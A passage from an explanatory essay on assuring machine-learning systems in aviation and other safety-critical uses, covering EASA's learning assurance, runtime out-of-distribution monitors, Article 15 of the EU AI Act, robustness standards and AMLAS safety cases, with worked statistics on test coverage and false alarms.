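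The data must also cover combinations of conditions. Five bands of distance, three of angle, four of light, four of weather and three states of the markings make 720 combinations. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) count 16,856 combinations for road signs, based on 43 types of sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction. They accept that most practical systems cannot cover every combination, but they expect developers to find the gaps and explain why each one is acceptable.

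Testing one image per combination would show little about the runway detector's reliability. If the detector makes no mistakes on ten independent images, its true error rate for that combination could be as high as 26 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. To lower that limit to 1 per cent, engineers would need 299 images per combination without a mistake, or about 215,000 for all 720 combinations. They would need many more frames if they used consecutive ones from the same landing, because those are not independent.

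Developers of self-driving cars usually build their domains from scenarios, such as another car cutting in. *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (Kaakai, Adibhatla and colleagues, 2023) instead defines aviation domains through the parameters of the data. This makes gaps easier to count, but only for the parameters that someone has listed. The hypothetical domain above has no parameter for dirt on the lens or building work beside the runway, so a data set could cover all 720 combinations without including either.

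### EASA's requirements and their status

Existing aviation standards assume that engineers work from written requirements. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) explains that these standards are insufficient for AI because data drives its development. EASA's alternative, learning assurance, requires developers to show that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the resulting component meets its requirements with sufficient generalisation and robustness.

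The concept paper describes the main challenge as giving enough confidence that a model will perform adequately on new operational data and be "robust in all foreseeable conditions". This is more modest than Ashmore and colleagues' claim about regularisation, which concerned unforeseen deviations.

The concept paper also lists the trade-off between bias and variance as a challenge. A model with high variance changes a lot when its training sample changes, while one with high bias is too rigid to fit the true relation. Raising a penalty's strength, λ, usually lowers the variance and raises the bias, so regularisation is one way to manage the trade-off. But the trade-off concerns different samples from one distribution. A developer could find the best balance for images from ten airports and still have a model that fails at an eleventh.

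For a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA (2026) suggested questions that regulators could put to applicants. For example, regulators could ask where the boundaries of the intended domain lie, what the system should not be used for, and whether the validation evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions as well as normal ones. They could also ask how the applicant has verified that the model generalises and is robust. These questions are about evidence from the finished model, so an applicant could not answer them by naming a training method.

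The guidance is still developing. The 2024 concept paper describes its objectives as neither definitive nor detailed means of compliance. It covers only models that stop learning before approval and excludes reinforcement learning. On 3 June 2026, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue that adds reinforcement learning and more advanced automation. The consultation closed on 12 August.

EASA published its first rulemaking proposal on AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as detailed specifications that respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. *Navigating the Runway*, an article from the publisher Halldale, calls these requirements technology-independent. The proposal is the first part of a two-stage process, according to AINonline's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence AI Consultation* (2025). At the end of May 2026, the newest entry in EASA's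 *Notices of Proposed Amendment (NPAs)* concerned aerodromes, and the September conference paper mentioned no AI proposal other than the 2025 one.

### Monitoring for conditions outside the domain

Runtime monitoring checks, while a system is working, whether conditions still match those its developers planned for. For a listed parameter, this can be as simple as comparing a sensor reading with a limit. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detector intended only for daylight. The car measures the light level and returns control to the driver if it falls too low.

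An aircraft cannot stop in the air, so the equivalent of stopping for the runway detector would be to hand over to the pilot or abandon the landing and climb away. At 70 metres a second, an aircraft 1 km from the runway reaches it in about 14 seconds, so the alarm has to come early enough for the pilot to understand the situation and act.

The fallback also depends on who is in control. At Level 2A in EASA's classification, a system could continue an automatic landing, but the pilot can override it. At Level 3B no person oversees the system, so it cannot hand over control, and the aircraft would need an automatic manoeuvre that does not depend on the failed camera.

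Conditions that nobody listed are harder to detect. Hawkins and colleagues suggest checking statistically that inputs remain close to the training data. For example, an engineer could describe each image by a few hundred of the network's internal features, measure how far a new image lies from the training images, and raise an alarm if the distance exceeds a threshold. The engineer doesn't have to know whether the cause is dirt, smoke or a new kind of runway light. This addresses unanticipated shift more directly than regularisation does, because the system can stop relying on a model that may be wrong, whether or not training has made it robust.

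The usefulness of such a monitor depends on its false-alarm rate, which is the share of ordinary cases that trigger it, and its detection rate, which is the share of dangerous departures that it catches. An engineer can set the false-alarm rate using ordinary images. If 99 per cent of them have distances below the threshold, the rate is about 1 per cent per image. The detection rate is harder to establish because nobody has a sample of all unlisted conditions. Engineers can measure it for smoke or dirt, but they then have to assume that the results are informative about conditions they did not test.

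Even a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent per image can be far too high. Suppose the system checks 60 images during an approach and responds to any single alarm. If false alarms are independent, 45 per cent of ordinary approaches will have at least one false alarm. Waiting for several alarms in a row would reduce that percentage but delay the response to a real problem.

Suppose engineers improve the monitor until it catches 90 per cent of approaches with a dangerous unlisted condition and gives a false alarm on 1 per cent of the others. If one approach in 1,000 has such a condition, then in 100,000 approaches the monitor catches 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and interrupts 999 ordinary ones, so only about 8 per cent of its alarms are justified. Whether this is acceptable depends on how harmful the 90 failures would have been and on the risk and cost of the unnecessary climbs.

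A monitor that flags unfamiliar images could raise an alarm over a newly painted terminal even though the model still finds the runway easily. It might also raise no alarm when a taxiway that looks like a runway causes a serious mistake, because every part of the image is familiar. The CoinRun agents faced a similar problem when the coin moved, since a level with the coin halfway along looks much like any other. A monitor that checks only inputs will also miss a concept shift in which the same inputs now call for different answers.

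Monitoring the outputs can help. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that needs 80 per cent accuracy but cannot achieve it on every frame, so the car uses the majority answer from a short series of frames. If each of five frames were right 80 per cent of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right 94 per cent of the time. In fog, however, all five frames would be foggy, and taking a majority does not help if they all fail together.

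### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers many kinds of product and service. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) explains that these systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. If a system keeps learning after it is sold, its provider must reduce the risk that biased outputs influence its later training.

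Article 15 gives no metrics, test conditions or acceptable limits. For example, it does not specify how robust a tumour detector must be, or whether the detector must work with a new scanner. The Act provides for the European Commission to work with others on developing the benchmarks and measurement methods that are still missing.

One of the Act's recitals, which explain its purpose, mentions unexpected situations among the things a system should withstand, whereas the duty to manage risks covers foreseeable risks. A provider can test for foreseeable risks one by one, but it is unclear what evidence would show that a system can withstand unexpected situations.

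Technical standards are supposed to fill these gaps. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Providers do not have to use them, but a system that follows them is presumed to comply with the Act, so their definition of robustness matters considerably in practice.

In November 2025, Tamponi and colleagues found only one international robustness standard that Europe had adopted, the technical report ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, which gives an overview of methods for assessing neural networks. Europe had not adopted the second part, on formal proofs, and the third, on adversarial attacks and distribution shift, was still in preparation. The standards bodies had missed the 30 April 2025 deadline for the standards for the AI Act as a whole, and they then expected to finish them by early 2026.

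According to Tamponi and colleagues, the adopted report describes robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances". No system could literally meet this definition, which is why Freiesleben and Grote require anyone claiming robustness to state the range over which it holds.

### Layered standards and uniform thresholds

Tamponi and colleagues want standards to depend more on the application. Like Freiesleben and Grote, they start by separating the performance that should stay stable from the changes the system must withstand. The relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model.

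They compare two medical classifiers. One detected kidney cancer in microscope images, and researchers tested it against six kinds of adversarial attack. The other detected signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays. Its developers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States. Both classifiers used convolutional networks and the same main measure of performance, but passing one test would show little about whether a classifier could pass the other.

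The comparison also shows why it is risky to let providers choose the relevant changes. The kidney classifier's test images came from a different source than its training images, so a new stain or scanner might have mattered as much as an attack. A provider that tested only for attacks could call its choice appropriate to the context while leaving out a common cause of failure.

Tamponi and colleagues propose several layers to reduce this freedom. General standards would define shared terms and principles. Sector standards would list the likely changes, their causes and ways to reduce their effects. Standards bodies would maintain a repository of recommended tests, metrics and benchmarks. Providers could propose new methods and report their experience, so the repository could change faster than a formal standard.

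This would help a small company that does not know where to start. But providers might propose tests that their own products pass, so the standards bodies would need enough independent expertise to judge them. The proposals would also be informative only, and a company that used one before it was formally adopted could not rely on it for the presumption of conformity.

The case for uniform thresholds is that providers could not choose lenient ones, inspectors could check results more easily and buyers could compare products. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre also prefers a small number of general requirements, with sector rules only where strictly necessary. Yet it expects the general requirements to be clear and prescriptive enough for particular uses, a combination that Tamponi and colleagues consider hardly feasible.

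Uniform accuracy thresholds fail when different errors have different consequences. Suppose two filters for children's videos each check 1,000 videos, of which 100 are harmful. The first lets through 40 harmful videos and makes no other mistakes, so its accuracy is 96 per cent. The second blocks every harmful video but also 60 harmless ones, so its accuracy is 94 per cent. With a uniform threshold of 95 per cent, the first filter would pass and the second would fail, although parents would probably prefer the second.

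A reasonable compromise is for a general standard to require every provider to complete the five-part claim from the haze example. Sector standards could then set minimum ranges and limits, so that a provider could not omit new scanners or choose a very weak threshold. Aviation is already moving in this direction with EASA's 2025 proposal, which responds to the general requirements of the AI Act.

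### From a hazard to test evidence

AMLAS is an example of a uniform method without uniform thresholds. Developers of systems as different as medical scanners and cars can use it to build a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe for a particular use and environment. It shares two authors with Ashmore and colleagues' survey and uses the survey's examples of flooded roads and failed sensors.

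Consider the hazard that a self-driving car hits someone at a crossing. Hawkins and colleagues do not begin by asking the network to be robust. They begin with what the car needs in order to avoid the accident, and make each requirement more precise:

1. When the car is 50 metres from the crossing, the component must identify pedestrians on or near it in their correct positions.
2. Any box that the network draws around a pedestrian must be no more than 10 per cent larger, in any dimension, than the smallest box that would fit.
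3. The network must detect whether anyone is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93, and locate them to within 5 pixels.
4. It must perform as required across the defined range of lighting, whatever the person's pose.

The last requirement determines what data the developers need. They might have to collect images at all times of day, in sunlight, under cloud, in street lighting and on country roads lit only by headlights. The developers must not see the separate set of images used for verification. The people who assemble this set look for realistic ways to make the model fail, including difficult combinations of conditions that are rare in ordinary driving.

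Every safety requirement then needs at least one test or formal proof. Suppose that the network's accuracy is 0.97 in daylight and 0.80 at night, and that 90% of the verification images show daylight. The average is 0.953, above the required 0.93, but the network fails the lighting requirement. The developers could collect more night images and train again. They could instead restrict the domain to daylight and add a light sensor that triggers a handover, but the safety case would then also need evidence that the sensor and handover work.

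A formal proof must also relate to the hazard. Hawkins and colleagues therefore prefer results about levels of blur, like DeepCert's, to guarantees about pixel values.

This chain lets a reviewer question each step, for example by asking why 0.93 is high enough, since a pedestrian detector that is wrong 7 per cent of the time sounds dangerous. The answer might be that the car combines many frames or has another sensor, but the safety case must then include evidence for that. AMLAS does not establish that 0.93 is safe. Its steps also cannot reveal a hazard that nobody has identified, although Hawkins and colleagues recommend repeating the safety analysis as testing uncovers new failures.

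Keeping the verification images hidden also prevents developers from tuning λ on them. This protection weakens if the team sees the failures, changes λ and runs the same test again. After enough attempts, the team has effectively tuned λ on the verification images and needs new ones.

### Whether "we used regularisation" is evidence

In AMLAS, developers record and justify their decisions, including those about regularisation, in the model development log. Hawkins and colleagues give two sample entries. In one, the developers stopped training when the loss had barely changed for ten iterations, to avoid overfitting and make the model work in the presence of noise. In the other, they penalised the number of neurons to find the simplest model that met the safety requirements.

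These entries can support a claim that the developers chose a suitable model, tuned it sensibly and followed a reasonable process. A claim that the model meets a safety requirement needs test results or formal proofs. In the first sample entry, early stopping may have been a sensible precaution against noise, but only a test with noise can show that it worked. Tamponi and colleagues mention regularisation coefficients among the settings developers can tune for robustness, and they treat testing as a separate task.

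A reviewer who knows nothing about the conditions a model will meet cannot tell whether a regulariser has made it safer or more dangerous. A strong weight penalty lowered worst-group accuracy on the bird photographs under ordinary training, and training with noise has made classifiers worse in fog. Evidence about the training process is therefore not enough to show that a model is safe in unlisted conditions. This is true even if a developer has no other evidence to offer because no test can cover those conditions.

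The developers would learn more by comparing several models trained with the penalty to several trained without it. They could choose λ on the development data, then test all the models on verification images from conditions that had no role in that choice. A consistent gain across many such conditions would be some evidence that the penalty also helps in others. This evidence would still be weaker than a direct test of the condition of interest, and the developers would have to explain in the safety case why the unlisted conditions should resemble the tested ones.

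For a linear model, regularisation can contribute to a formal proof, because smaller weights lower the limit on how far sensor errors of a known maximum size can move a prediction. The evidence is the calculated limit, the measurements of the sensor and the model's accuracy on correct readings. It would be just as good if the engineer had found the same weights without regularisation.
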